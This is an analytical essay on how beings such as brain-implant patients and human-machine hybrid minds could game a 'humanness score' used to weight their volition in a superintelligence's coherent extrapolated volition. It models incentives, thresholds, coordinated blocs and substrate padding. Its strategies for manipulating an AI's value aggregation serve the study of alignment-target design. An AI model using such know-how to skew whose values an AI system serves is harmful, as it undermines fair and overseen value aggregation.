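# Gaming a humanness score to gain weight in an aggregated extrapolated volition

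## What is a humanness score, and why would anyone try to raise it?

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. The idea comes from debates over what a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human, ought to do once its builders can choose its goal. Some proposals have the AI work out the extrapolated volitions of many people, combine them and act on the result. Any such proposal needs a rule for whose volition counts and how much. One possible rule is to weight each being's volition by a humanness score, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how human the being is. Few writers have discussed such a score by name, but many have written about weighted votes and about measures that can be manipulated.

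### Whose volition counts

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gave the best-known plan of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Extrapolation means working out the volition from the decision. Here the AI only needs to know where the diamond is. For larger questions, it would have to model what Fred would conclude after years of learning, arguing with other people and growing into someone he would rather be.

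Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does this for all of humankind and acts where the extrapolated volitions agree, rather than by majority vote. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting procedure, to be used first to work out what should replace it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the reference site Arbital, adds that nobody should attempt CEV with their first advanced AI because it is too hard to get right.

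The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky's default is "humanity's billions as they exist today", who can then decide together whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Arbital's version has the same base and gives everyone in it, including the programmers, equal weight, largely because "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that most parties could agree on. Yudkowsky also disliked the suggestion that wiser and kinder people should count for more, saying that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom into the system would be "taking over the world by proxy".

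Equal weight for all living humans works as long as everybody can tell who is a living human.

### Where a yes or no gives out

Ines, an imagined patient, had a stroke at fifty, and surgeons replaced the damaged part of her brain with an implant. It worked so well that she had more of her brain replaced over the next twenty years, first for memory and later for speed. At seventy, 60 per cent of her brain is hardware. Her family never noticed a sudden change in her. A second imagined case is a hybrid mind, which runs partly on living human tissue and partly on artificial hardware. A laboratory grew millions of human neurons, wired them to a large artificial network and trained the two together. The resulting mind talks, makes plans and asks to go on existing. It has human cells but no parents, childhood or body.

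A yes-or-no rule has to draw a line somewhere in Ines's twenty years, so one operation leaves her vote intact and the next takes it away entirely, though the two may differ by a gram of tissue. A rule that anyone born human stays human avoids this, but it would still count Ines as human if nothing of her memory or character survived the replacement. Both answers look bad for the hybrid. Excluding it ignores living human tissue that may be doing much of the thinking, while including it gives a laboratory product the same say as a person, and the laboratory can soon make another.

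The obvious compromise is to give every being a graded voting weight, which is how much its extrapolated volition counts when the AI combines the volitions. A baseline (unenhanced) human scores 1, while Ines might get 0.8 and the hybrid 0.3. Unequal weights have a precedent. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists several defensible ways of combining values, including giving "more advanced" individuals more say, for instance humans over less intelligent animals.

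Yudkowsky's complaint about weighting by wisdom only partly applies to a humanness score, because the score does not rank ordinary people against one another. But someone still has to define "human" before the process starts. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot leave this definition to the AI or to a vote, because the starting rule determines who can vote on who else gets a vote. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

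A hybrid that raises its score from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the weight a superintelligence gives its wishes. The first round matters most, because its outcome may rewrite the rules for every later round, including the rule about who counts. A hybrid might also want a higher score to protect itself, since Yudkowsky concedes that a large, coherent majority might vote to disenfranchise everyone else. A being with a low score may still be protected. Arbital argues that animals can do without votes if a minority of humans cares strongly enough about them. The same might hold for hybrids with human friends, though I doubt Ines would accept that protection in place of her vote.

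Yudkowsky noticed a version of this temptation in 2004, and hoped that personal details would affect the extrapolation only in ways too opaque to encourage people to manipulate their own vote. A published humanness score would have almost none of that opacity.

### What a score could read

A substrate measure scores a being by what it is made of. The crudest version takes the share of its thinking parts that is living human tissue, which gives Ines 0.4. Finer versions could weight cells by the work they do, or use the genome. A laboratory can check the score without asking the being anything, but tissue may not be what anybody cared about when they said that humans should decide. Ines scores far lower at seventy than at fifty, though her family would say that she is the same woman.

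A behavioural measure scores how much a being acts and responds like baseline humans. Examiners might compare answers to moral dilemmas, reactions to jokes, or mistakes made when hurried. Ines would score near 1, and so might a hybrid that had learned from enough human conversation. The comparison needs a reference group, but baseline humans vary so much that a person at the edge of the human range can resemble the average less than a good imitation does.

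A value measure scores how closely a being's values resemble those of baseline humans. This is the measure closest to the purpose of CEV, which is based on what beings want. It is also the most politically awkward, because a rule that takes weight away from minds with unusual values is close to a rule that takes weight away from dissenters. A designer would also have to choose whether a being's values should resemble what Yudkowsky calls "human", meaning what people are, or "humane", meaning what people wish they were.

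### Goodhart's law

All three are proxies. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) uses "proxy" for what a decision-maker measures in place of the "key characteristic", the quality they care about but can only estimate. Its example is drunk driving, where the key characteristic is impairment and the proxy is alcohol in the breath or blood. Alcohol is a very close proxy for impairment, and nobody has a proxy half as good for humanness.

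The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for control. The popular version runs "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors. Some of the hybrids with the best humanness scores are there because the test erred in their favour.
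- Extremal: at extreme scores the old relationship no longer holds. A mind that gives the most typical human answer to every question scores higher than any real person, and real people are never that typical.
- Causal: the rule-maker's own intervention breaks the link. The authorities give every hybrid a supply of human neurons to make it more human, and tissue share goes up while nothing else changes.
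- Adversarial: someone with different goals breaks the link. A hybrid grows a slab of idle neurons because the score counts neurons.

Only the last item on the list is gaming, but the other mechanisms matter because a gamer can use them. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary may push a measure into its extreme range, make ordinary noise worse or tamper with causes. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that "adversarial" is for this reason too broad to be a very useful category, and that "regressional" does not sound like what Goodhart had in mind. The first objection seems right to the extent that "adversarial" specifies who broke the measure but not how.

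The closest match in the taxonomy is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A humanness score would also act as a bounty, whether or not its designers thought of it as one, and adding idle neurons to raise the score would be like breeding cobras to collect the payment.

The amount of damage depends on the errors in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, since a careful judge can discount high scores in advance. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which the measure M equals the goal G plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is weak. If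 very large errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own), then among the top scorers a higher M goes with a lower G. A humanness score is capped at 1, so this result applies only to the raw readings behind it, and the worst cases would score 1, the same as baseline humans. But very large errors are plausible in a population where most beings leave themselves alone and a few can rebuild themselves at will.

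### When gaming is possible

When the score is only a loose proxy, a being can game it if it knows the scoring rule, can change what the rule measures, and can make that change before the measurement.

One way to try to remove the first condition is to keep the metric secret. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that participants cannot game a metric they do not know, but that secrecy helps less when they can guess it. This metric would be easy to guess, since anyone told that an AI will weigh beings by how human they are can think of tissue, manners and values within a minute.

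The second condition normally prevents a great deal of gaming. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of gaming, because people can seldom falsify their data and have to change their behaviour instead, which is often difficult. Their argument concerns people, who can't change most of their features. A hybrid mind may be able to swap tissue, retrain its responses or edit its preferences, and Ines can do some of this too. A score for minds that can rebuild themselves therefore can't safely rely on traits that are safe to measure in credit applicants.

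Manheim points out that a metric chosen after everyone has acted is in effect secret. A cut-off date also uses timing to limit gaming, because only facts from before that date decide who is eligible or how much they count.

### Gaming or becoming more human

Gaming a score means raising it without gaining more of what it was meant to measure. A being can also raise its humanness score by becoming more human. Nobody has an obvious reason to object to that, but it is hard to distinguish from gaming.

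*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. When a person who knows the scoring rule changes some of their features, the change is gaming if it raises their predicted quality but not their true quality, and improvement if it raises both. Their example is a firm that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who contribute more will improve. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming. The data can look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

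Humanness is harder to check than programming skill. Someone who thinks human tissue makes a mind human will see a hybrid that grafts on working neurons as becoming more human, while someone who thinks human minds merely happen to come in human tissue will see it as padding its score. The firm could hire the programmer and find out how skilled they were. No later test can show how human the hybrid was, because the parties disagree about what humanness (Y) is, and causal inference cannot settle that disagreement.

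A rule based only on a symptom does not always lead to gaming, though. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which a cause X affects a quality Y, Y affects a symptom Z, and the rule is based only on Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people change both, and Y rises. Similarly, if the easiest way to act like a human for years is to acquire human dispositions, then a score based only on conduct would produce real change. Whether it is the easiest way is an empirical question about minds that do not exist yet.

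Researchers also disagree about how bad gaming is. The operator of a system often calls a change "gaming" just because they dislike it. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes a shift from work that treats every strategic response as gaming to work in which agents can either game or improve. The newer work includes a result that a simple linear rule can steer rational agents towards real improvement. Miller and colleagues observe that such schemes assume the evaluator already knows which efforts are real. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses people's strategic responses to discover which features matter. Bambauer and Zarsky grant that gaming usually makes a proxy less accurate, but they also count it as an exercise of autonomy because it gives people some control over the terms on which others judge them.

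Suppose Ines has her newest implant removed a month before the reading and put back a month after. Almost anyone would call that gaming. If she leaves it out for good, she gives up some of her memory for a larger say in the future, and it is much less clear whether that is gaming.

### Where self-alteration fits among manipulations

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides the design of any system that acts on a society's combined values into decisions about standing (who counts), measurement (how the system finds out what they value) and aggregation (how it combines those values). In the 2024 paper, Baum asks how people could manipulate each decision while designers are building the system or once it is running.

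The bluntest way to manipulate standing, meaning whose values count, is to kill people. If one country builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, a second country that has invested in weapons can wipe out the first, and the AI will then serve the survivors. A milder method is to exclude people, as when white Americans used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Baum also cites lies about the date of an election and employers who refuse time off to vote. Fertility policy changes who will exist to be counted, and Baum's examples are Israel's efforts to maintain a Jewish majority and the forced sterilisation of minorities elsewhere. Finally, if AI systems have standing, someone can mass-produce them, perhaps by copying software onto new machines.

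Each of these changes which beings exist or take part. A being can also alter itself to gain or increase its standing. The number of beings and the rule then stay the same, but one member of the base counts for more. In Baum's table of manipulations, the cell closest to this case is the manipulation of aggregation in a running system. The table marks it as not applicable, on the ground that changing how values are combined means changing the design. That no longer holds when weights are graded, because the hybrid with idle neurons changes its own weight without changing the design.

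Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts the combined values in a direction the actor prefers, and accepts that some manipulation is good. Teaching ethics is one example. A hybrid that sincerely became more human to have more say would also be manipulating the values in this sense, but it would not be gaming the score.

### Four yardsticks

Substrate, behavioural and value measures fail in different ways, so it helps to judge them by the same criteria. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives general criteria for metrics, including cost, fairness and resistance to corruption. Four narrower criteria suit a humanness score.

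The first yardstick is how hard the score is to raise. In the standard model, which Miller and colleagues also use, an agent picks the change with the largest benefit after subtracting its cost, so a measure is safer if it is harder to move. That difficulty is measured from the being's natural score, which is the score it would have if it did nothing to change it.

Another question is whether gaming the score changes what the being wants. This doesn't matter for ordinary metrics, since a bonus is worth having even if one's values change along the way. But a humanness score determines how much influence the being's own volition gets. A hybrid that grafts on idle neurons keeps its wishes and gets more weight for them. If it has to rewrite its values to score well, the extra weight goes to the rewritten values, and it may gain nothing it originally wanted.

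The third is detection. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) studies agents who inflate what they report, using billing under Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, as its test case. It finds that an auditor cannot in general determine how strongly a given agent is inclined to game, but can rank agents by that inclination. The method assumes that gaming explains all the differences between agents, which would be a bad assumption about beings made of different things. The paper also warns that people can use accusations of gaming as a weapon, and that some are less able than others to answer them.

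The last criterion for a humanness measure is whether it wrongly marks people down. Yudkowsky raises infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease as hard cases for extrapolation, and they are also hard for a behavioural measure to score. None of them is enhanced, so a measure that gives an infant 0.6 is wrong. Precautions against gaming can add to the harm. *Gaming Helps!* recounts earlier findings that classifiers hardened against manipulation force even qualified people to spend money on looking qualified, and that unequal ability to game leads to unfair results. Under a strict substrate measure, Ines might have to buy neurons she doesn't otherwise need to keep the vote she was born with.

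## When does it pay a being to change itself for more weight?

A being benefits from raising its score when the extra weight is worth more to it than what it gives up to change. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of calculation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their observable features. Contestant reads the rule and may give something up to change those features before the decision. The paper's opening example uses the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Going from 50 books to 100 would cost them only the price of 50 more.

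Jury moves first and has to stick to its rule, so Contestant knows the rule when responding. A published humanness score would put the AI's designers in Jury's position and every being that can alter itself in Contestant's. The main difference is that a humanness score determines weight by degrees, while Jury only accepts or rejects.

### The best response

Take a hybrid with natural score h that changes itself and presents the score s. Let b be the value it places on one full unit of weight, which is the difference between having no say and having a baseline human's say. Let the change cost k(s − h)²/2, where k measures how hard this being finds it to change. Because of the square, going twice as far costs four times as much. If weight equals score, the hybrid picks the s that maximises

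bs − k(s − h)²/2.

At score s, raising the score further gains the hybrid b per unit, at a cost of k(s − h) per unit. This cost starts at zero and rises with s, so the hybrid should raise its score until the cost equals the gain, at s = h + b/k, or until the score reaches 1, if that comes first. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses a cost of the same form for websites that tune themselves to a search engine. In its terms, h is the "natural action" and a low k is a high "gaming ability".

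A sliding scale gives every being that scores below 1 some reason to change itself, however little it cares about weight, because the first small step requires almost no sacrifice. How far it moves depends on b/k, the strength of its motive relative to the difficulty of changing, so a weakly motivated being that changes easily can game the score as much as a strongly motivated one that finds change hard.

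Suppose a world has 900 baseline humans, who score 1, and 100 hybrids, whose natural score is 0.4, the same as Ines's on a crude count of tissue. Let k be 1 and b be 0.3. If nobody changes, the hybrids hold 40 of 940 units of weight, or 4.3 per cent. If the hybrids respond to the rule, each raises its score to 0.7 and together they hold 70 of 970 units, or 7.2 per cent. Each hybrid gives up 0.045 to make the change and gains weight that it values at 0.09.

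The example holds b fixed for simplicity. Strictly, a being cares about its share of the total, and a unit of weight gives a smaller share when others are gaining weight too. The total here grows by only about 3 per cent, so the error is small. It would be large in a world with no baseline humans. A hundred hybrids alone would still each be tempted to move from 0.4 to 0.7, but once all had moved, each would have the same share as before and be worse off by 0.045. With the humans present, the hybrids' gain comes out of the humans' share, which falls from 95.7 to 92.8 per cent even though no human has changed.

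The incentive also applies to humans considering enhancement. Under a sliding scale, an implant that lowers someone's humanness score from 1 to 0.9 takes away a tenth of their vote, and some people would therefore turn down an implant they needed.

### Pass marks

A designer might prefer a threshold, for instance giving full weight to any being that scores at least 0.8 and none to the rest. A being that crosses the threshold gains b, however far it had to move. Hardt and colleagues' Contestant faces the same choice, and moves only if it gains more from acceptance than the least it could lose by moving far enough to be accepted. With k = 1, a being below the threshold crosses when (0.8 − h)²/2 is less than b.

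If b is only 0.02, every being with a natural score above 0.6 crosses. If b is 0.3, nearly every being does, because the cutoff falls to about 0.03. The two rules compare as follows for the 100 hybrids at 0.4.

| Rule | Value of a unit of weight (b) | Score each hybrid presents | Hybrids' share of total weight | Cost to each hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight equals score | 0.02 | 0.42 | 4.5% | 0.0002 |
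| Weight equals score | 0.3 | 0.70 | 7.2% | 0.045 |
| Full weight from 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0% | 0 |
| Full weight from 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.08 |

The threshold prevents all gaming by these hybrids when the stakes are low but none when they are high. The sliding scale allows a little gaming at low stakes and a moderate amount at high ones. Since nobody knows how much a share in a superintelligence's decisions is worth to a hybrid, the sliding scale looks safer. The threshold also brings back the sudden jump in weight that graded weights were supposed to remove, because a hybrid at 0.59 may end up with no vote while one at 0.61 changes itself to get a full vote.

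Thresholds do leave better evidence of gaming than sliding scales. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account, in which a rational applicant makes the smallest change that gets them over the threshold. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for scores that add up several features, when the effort of changing each feature is proportional to the size of the change. Only applicants in a band just below the threshold move, and they land exactly on it. In the low-stakes case, an inspector would find nobody between 0.6 and 0.8 and a cluster at 0.8. A sliding scale shifts everyone by a similar amount and leaves no such gap.

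Shrivastava and colleagues also show that a designer who knows the farthest applicants will move to pass can raise the line by that distance, so that only those who deserved to pass will still reach it. At b = 0.02, the line would move from 0.8 to 1. At b = 0.3, it would have to move to about 1.57, but no being can score more than 1.

In their model, applicants also put all their effort into whichever feature raises the score most per unit of effort. Suppose a humanness score gives equal weight to tissue and conduct, and a point of tissue takes four times as much effort to gain as a point of conduct. Every hybrid that games the score will then do it through conduct, and the tissue test will stop nobody as long as conduct alone can make up the difference. If each further point is harder to gain than the last, applicants spread their effort across both features, as *The Double-Edged Sword of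 Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) shows for quadratic costs. Most of the effort still goes into the easier feature, so adding a test that is hard to game protects a combined score less than one might hope.

### Unequal means

So far every hybrid has had the same k. Suppose two hybrids have a natural score of 0.4, but one has k = 1 and the other has k = 4, perhaps because it is poorer or its hardware is harder to replace. With b at 0.3 and weight equal to score, their scores end at 0.7 and 0.475. The AI would treat the first as much more human than the second, though they differ only in k. A third hybrid with a natural score of 0.6 and k = 4 ends at 0.675, below the first hybrid, which was less human to begin with.

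*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general. When people differ both in their natural action and in the cost of exaggerating it, an observer who sees only the result cannot tell the two apart. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Suppose the hybrids' natural scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of the hybrids have k = 1 and half k = 4, regardless of natural score. At b = 0.1, natural scores account for 88 per cent of the variance in the scores the hybrids present. At b = 0.3, they account for 44 per cent, and differences in k account for the rest.

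If all the hybrids had the same k, the designers could subtract 0.3 from every score below 1. At a score of 1, they still couldn't tell a hybrid with a natural score of 0.7 from a baseline human. They can't make this correction when k varies and they don't know each hybrid's k. Frankel and Kartik's remedy is to make the outcome depend less on the score, but that has a drawback too.

*Muddled Information* also finds that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the original observers. If employers, insurers or immigration officers also used the humanness score, hybrids would have more reasons to raise it, and the AI would learn less from it.

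It also matters whether the beings best able to game the score have high or low natural scores. Their natural scores might be high, as when richer pupils are both better taught and better coached for the test. They might also be low, as Frankel and Kartik suggest in the case of sellers who pay for fake reviews, who may also be the ones who cut corners on their products. Hybrids seem closer to the sellers, at least where hardware is easier to alter than living tissue, because the least human would then have the most parts they can easily change. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) adds that an institution that toughens its rule against gaming also widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

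### Spence's condition

Costly signals can still be informative. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) asked when an employer can learn anything from a qualification that applicants choose to acquire. In his example, half of the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and education doesn't change their output. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everybody else. If y* is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive workers more than the extra 1 in pay and the more productive ones less, so only the more productive workers get the education and the employer can tell the two groups apart.

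In Spence's model, a signal tells an employer who has more of a quality because those people find the signal easier to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. For a humanness score to meet this condition, raising it must be easier for beings that are more human.

When k is the same for everyone, the sliding scale meets this condition, because a hybrid that starts at 0.6 is closer to 0.7 than one that starts at 0.4. When k differs, the less human hybrid can face the lower cost. At a presented score of 0.7, raising the score further costs 0.4 per unit for the hybrid with h = 0.6 and k = 4, but only 0.3 for the one with h = 0.4 and k = 1, which is why the less human hybrid ended up ahead.

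Spence notes that a characteristic can work as a signal for some jobs and fail for others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one kind of ability but not another. The same is true of measures of humanness. A mind that had a human childhood may find it easier to react like a human than a mind that did not, and in that case conduct would be evidence of humanness. A neuron count seems less informative, because it is harder to see why being more human would make neurons cheaper to buy.

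He also separates signals, which people can alter, from "indices", which they cannot. His indices include race, sex and age (age changes, but not by choice). A being that can rebuild itself can alter most indices, which makes them signals. The main exception is facts about its past, such as when and where it began.

Even a signal that sorts perfectly can leave everyone worse off. If nobody in Spence's example bought education, everyone would earn the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones earn 2 but education costs them more than 0.5, so both groups end up with less than 1.5. Similarly, hybrids could each give something up to prove they are more human than the others, when all of them would have preferred an average weight.

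### One vote among billions

An obvious objection is that the example has only a thousand beings, while a real extrapolation base would have billions. A slightly larger share of a decision made with eight billion others seems worth almost nothing, so it is hard to see why anyone would have surgery to get it.

The objection can be stated in the model's terms. Suppose influence is proportional to weight, and let V be the value to a hybrid of deciding everything alone. One unit of weight among eight billion is then worth V divided by eight billion, so for b to reach 0.3, V has to be 2.4 billion. With k = 1, a complete makeover from a score of 0 to a score of 1 costs 0.5, so the hybrid would have to value sole control of the future at nearly five billion times the cost of a complete makeover. A being that cares only about its own comfort could not plausibly value control that highly, especially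 since an AI acting on humanity's wishes would probably make it comfortable anyway.

But some beings care about more than their own comfort. A commenter on Arbital's article about CEV grants that growing wealth may resolve most conflicts among people who just want happy, normal lives, but says many people also have preferences about the world as a whole, which conflict because satisfying any of them uses resources. For a being with such preferences, V grows with the number of lives the decision affects. If it cares about each of eight billion lives as much as its own, an eight-billionth share of the decision is worth about as much to it as full control over one life. A superintelligence might also settle matters for everyone born later, which would make V larger still.

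The value of weight also depends on how the AI combines volitions. In a majority vote, one ballot matters only if the result is close. Arbital instead suggests something like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each party has limited influence and can use most of it on the few questions it cares about. A small increase in weight then reliably gets the being a little more of what it wants most.

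Some rules would make weight worth much more than that. A note added to Arbital's article in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's original version, where a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if negotiations fail. If 1 per cent of members would sincerely prefer a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as the best outcome is good, they can demand the whole future in return for giving up their 1 per cent chance. Yudkowsky accepts this as reason enough not to start from a random dictator. If a designer did so anyway, even a small rise in their humanness score would be extremely valuable to such members.

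When a rule requires broad agreement, extra weight can also give a group a veto. Suppose the AI acts only where 95 per cent of the total weight agrees. Before any gaming, the 900 humans hold 95.7 per cent and can proceed without the hybrids. Once the hybrids have moved to 0.7, the humans hold only 92.8 per cent, and the hybrids can block any action.

No single hybrid could have done that. The 100 would have to act together, which groups are known to find difficult. Suppose they all want the same things, and each values a unit of weight at 0.003 no matter which of them holds it. A hybrid deciding alone moves from 0.4 to 0.403. But each unit is worth 100 times 0.003, or 0.3, to the group as a whole, so the best joint plan is for everyone to go to 0.7. Each would lose 0.045 by changing and gain 0.09 from the added weight. But a hybrid that stays at 0.4 while the others change avoids the loss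 of 0.045 and gives up only 0.0009, the value to it of its own contribution. If they all reason this way, the plan fails. The veto has the same problem, since 25 hybrids at 0.7 are enough to secure it and each hybrid would rather the 25 were others.

Groups sometimes overcome this free-rider problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off the app to affect its surge prices. Hybrids might overcome it more easily than drivers if one laboratory built them all. A laboratory that wants its hybrids' values to prevail can pay for every change itself, with nobody free-riding on it.

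The objection also assumes that change is expensive. If k falls as fast as b, the best response stays the same. Surgery will probably never cost a billionth of what it does now, but a hybrid that can alter part of itself by installing a file may do so at almost no cost, particularly after another hybrid has worked out what to install.

Finally, a being may want the change for other reasons. Spence says in a note that education can also be enjoyable or bring status, and that these returns should be added to the wage. Suppose a hybrid with a natural score of 0.4 would like more living tissue for its own sake, enough to take it to 0.75 if weight did not matter. Going from there to a pass mark of 0.8 leaves it worse off by 0.00125, before counting the added weight, compared with 0.08 for a hybrid that has no such wish and starts from 0.4. Only the last 0.05 is a response to the rule, and it takes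 a motive one sixty-fourth as strong as the other hybrid would need.

So the objection holds for a solitary being with ordinary private wishes that would have to go through difficult surgery. This may describe most people in Ines's position, but it does not describe laboratories, organised movements or minds that can edit themselves easily, and these could shift the most weight.

### Beings that misjudge

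Lv and colleagues add three findings from the psychology of choice to the standard game. Instead of calculating b/k, real people count losses more heavily than gains, judge results against a rough personal reference point, and exaggerate small chances of success. Some applicants therefore give up on changes that would have left them better off, and others change themselves more than they need to.

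Their default setting multiplies losses by 2.25. If the hybrids in the example multiplied the cost of changing by that amount but were otherwise rational, they would stop at 0.53 instead of 0.7, and their share would reach 5.6 per cent instead of 7.2. With a pass mark of 0.8 and b at 0.1, a rational hybrid at 0.4 would change enough to pass, because the cost of 0.08 is less than b, but a loss-averse one would feel a cost of 0.18 and not change.

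Less gaming does not always mean a more accurate rule. Lv and colleagues trained classifiers on the assumption that applicants would respond rationally, then tested them on six datasets against simulated applicants with these biases. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower than against rational applicants. One cause is "over-defence", in which the designer raises the pass mark to stop gaming that never happens and so rejects people who deserved to pass. For instance, if the designer sets the pass mark at 1 because they expect everyone to inflate their score by 0.2, a hybrid that scores 0.9 without changing itself gets no weight. Because the applicants were simulated, the results show how much a wrong assumption reduces accuracy, but not how common the biases are.

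In a user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, participants who could see how much each feature counted tended to underrate the most important one and overrate the least important. The mistakes grew with more features or more uneven weights. The researchers also show in theory that an institution can do worse with applicants who make these mistakes than with applicants who game the score skillfully, if the deserving ones tend to fall short of the cutoff and the undeserving ones tend to overshoot it.

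Nobody has run such a study on hybrid minds. Confusion would probably limit gaming for a while after the designers published a humanness score, but it is unreliable protection because somebody would sell advice on raising the score. It would also hinder individuals more than laboratories, which are the bigger worry. A laboratory with a hundred hybrids can test a change on one of them and see how the score moves, while Ines has one brain and has to guess.

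## How easily can a measure of biological substrate be gamed?

How much a hybrid has to give up for a higher score depends on what the examiners measure. To measure substrate, they could count human DNA, living human cells, human neurons, or the share of the mind's work that human tissue does. Each version fixes a fault in the one before it, but a being that can rebuild itself can raise its score on any of them without changing how it thinks.

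### Human DNA

To measure DNA, an examiner would sequence samples from a being and calculate what fraction of the DNA is human. Chips contain no DNA, so hardware doesn't affect the score. Ines scores 1 at seventy, as she did at fifty. A warehouse of processors wired to a single dish of human neurons also scores 1, and a machine with no living parts could score 1 by acquiring one human cell. Comparing sequences letter by letter would not help much, because a chimpanzee would score about 0.99.

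A DNA measure is better at separating humans from other animals, and British law uses one for embryos. Section 4A of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* added, defines a "human admixed embryo" in five ways. It bans placing such an embryo in a woman, and bans creating, keeping or using one without a licence.

Four of the five definitions depend on the method used to make the embryo. One covers a human nucleus in an animal egg, which the official notes to the 2008 Act describe as mostly human apart from its animal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply energy and carry a little DNA of their own). Another covers a human embryo with one or more added animal cells, so a single mouse cell is enough. Only the last definition depends on proportions, covering any remaining mixture in which the animal DNA "is not predominant".

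That clause gives no percentage and doesn't specify whether to count cells, letters of DNA or the effects of genes. If a laboratory adds human cells to a mouse embryo until it has 40 human cells and 60 mouse cells, mouse DNA predominates by cell count and the embryo falls outside the definition. Adding 20 more human cells brings it inside. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the licence could stop at 40, and an embryo could also cross the line on its own if one kind of cell divided faster than the other. This vagueness does limited harm in embryo research because an embryo can't rearrange its own cells and would gain no vote by doing so, whereas a hybrid mind might be able to change its own substrate and have a reason to.

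### Living human cells

An examiner can include the hardware in the calculation again by counting living human cells as a share of all the being's parts. The examiner would have to count only the parts in the brain, or in whatever does the thinking, because a hybrid could otherwise raise its score by adding a tank of blood. A litre of human blood holds about five trillion red cells, roughly thirty times as many cells as a brain.

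About half of the cells in a human brain are not neurons. Most of these are glia, which feed, insulate and support neurons, and experiments on mice show that human glia can spread through another animal's brain. *Human astrocytes*, a review of research on one kind of glia, describes how Han and colleagues (2013) put human glial progenitors, cells that can still become several kinds of glia, into the forebrains of newborn mice with weak immune systems. The cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus and became astrocytes, which help to regulate signalling between neurons. They kept the large size, complex shape and fast calcium signals of human astrocytes. According to another review, *Astrocyte alterations in neurodegenerative pathologies*, the progenitors came from fetuses of 17 to 22 weeks, and the mice did better than usual in mazes and fear conditioning.

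The human share can keep growing after the injection. *Uses for humanised mouse models in precision medicine for neurodegenerative disease* reports, citing Windrem and others, that human progenitors outcompete their mouse counterparts until human astrocytes dominate the network. *An Overview of Astrocyte Responses in Genetically Induced Alzheimer's Disease Mouse Models* reports that human glia replaced the mouse glia within a year in shiverer mice, which lack most of the normal insulation around their nerve fibres. After one injection, the score of a hybrid built partly on animal tissue could therefore keep rising for months. Hardware doesn't die back to make room for cells, so a hybrid of human tissue and chips would have to do more to raise its human share.

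A cell count would make these mice substantially human, though every neuron in their brains is a mouse neuron. Their better learning is weak evidence of human abilities, because a mutation that causes dementia in people may also improve learning in mice. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* describes mice whose human glia carried a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease. The researchers associated the mutation with better spatial learning, especially in males, but urged caution in interpreting such a complex model.

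### Neurons, padding and denominators

Counting only neurons gives those mice a score of 0. It also comes closer to measuring the part of the brain that most people associate with thinking. A hybrid with 30 billion human neurons and 70 billion artificial units, each doing roughly the job of one neuron, would score 30 per cent.

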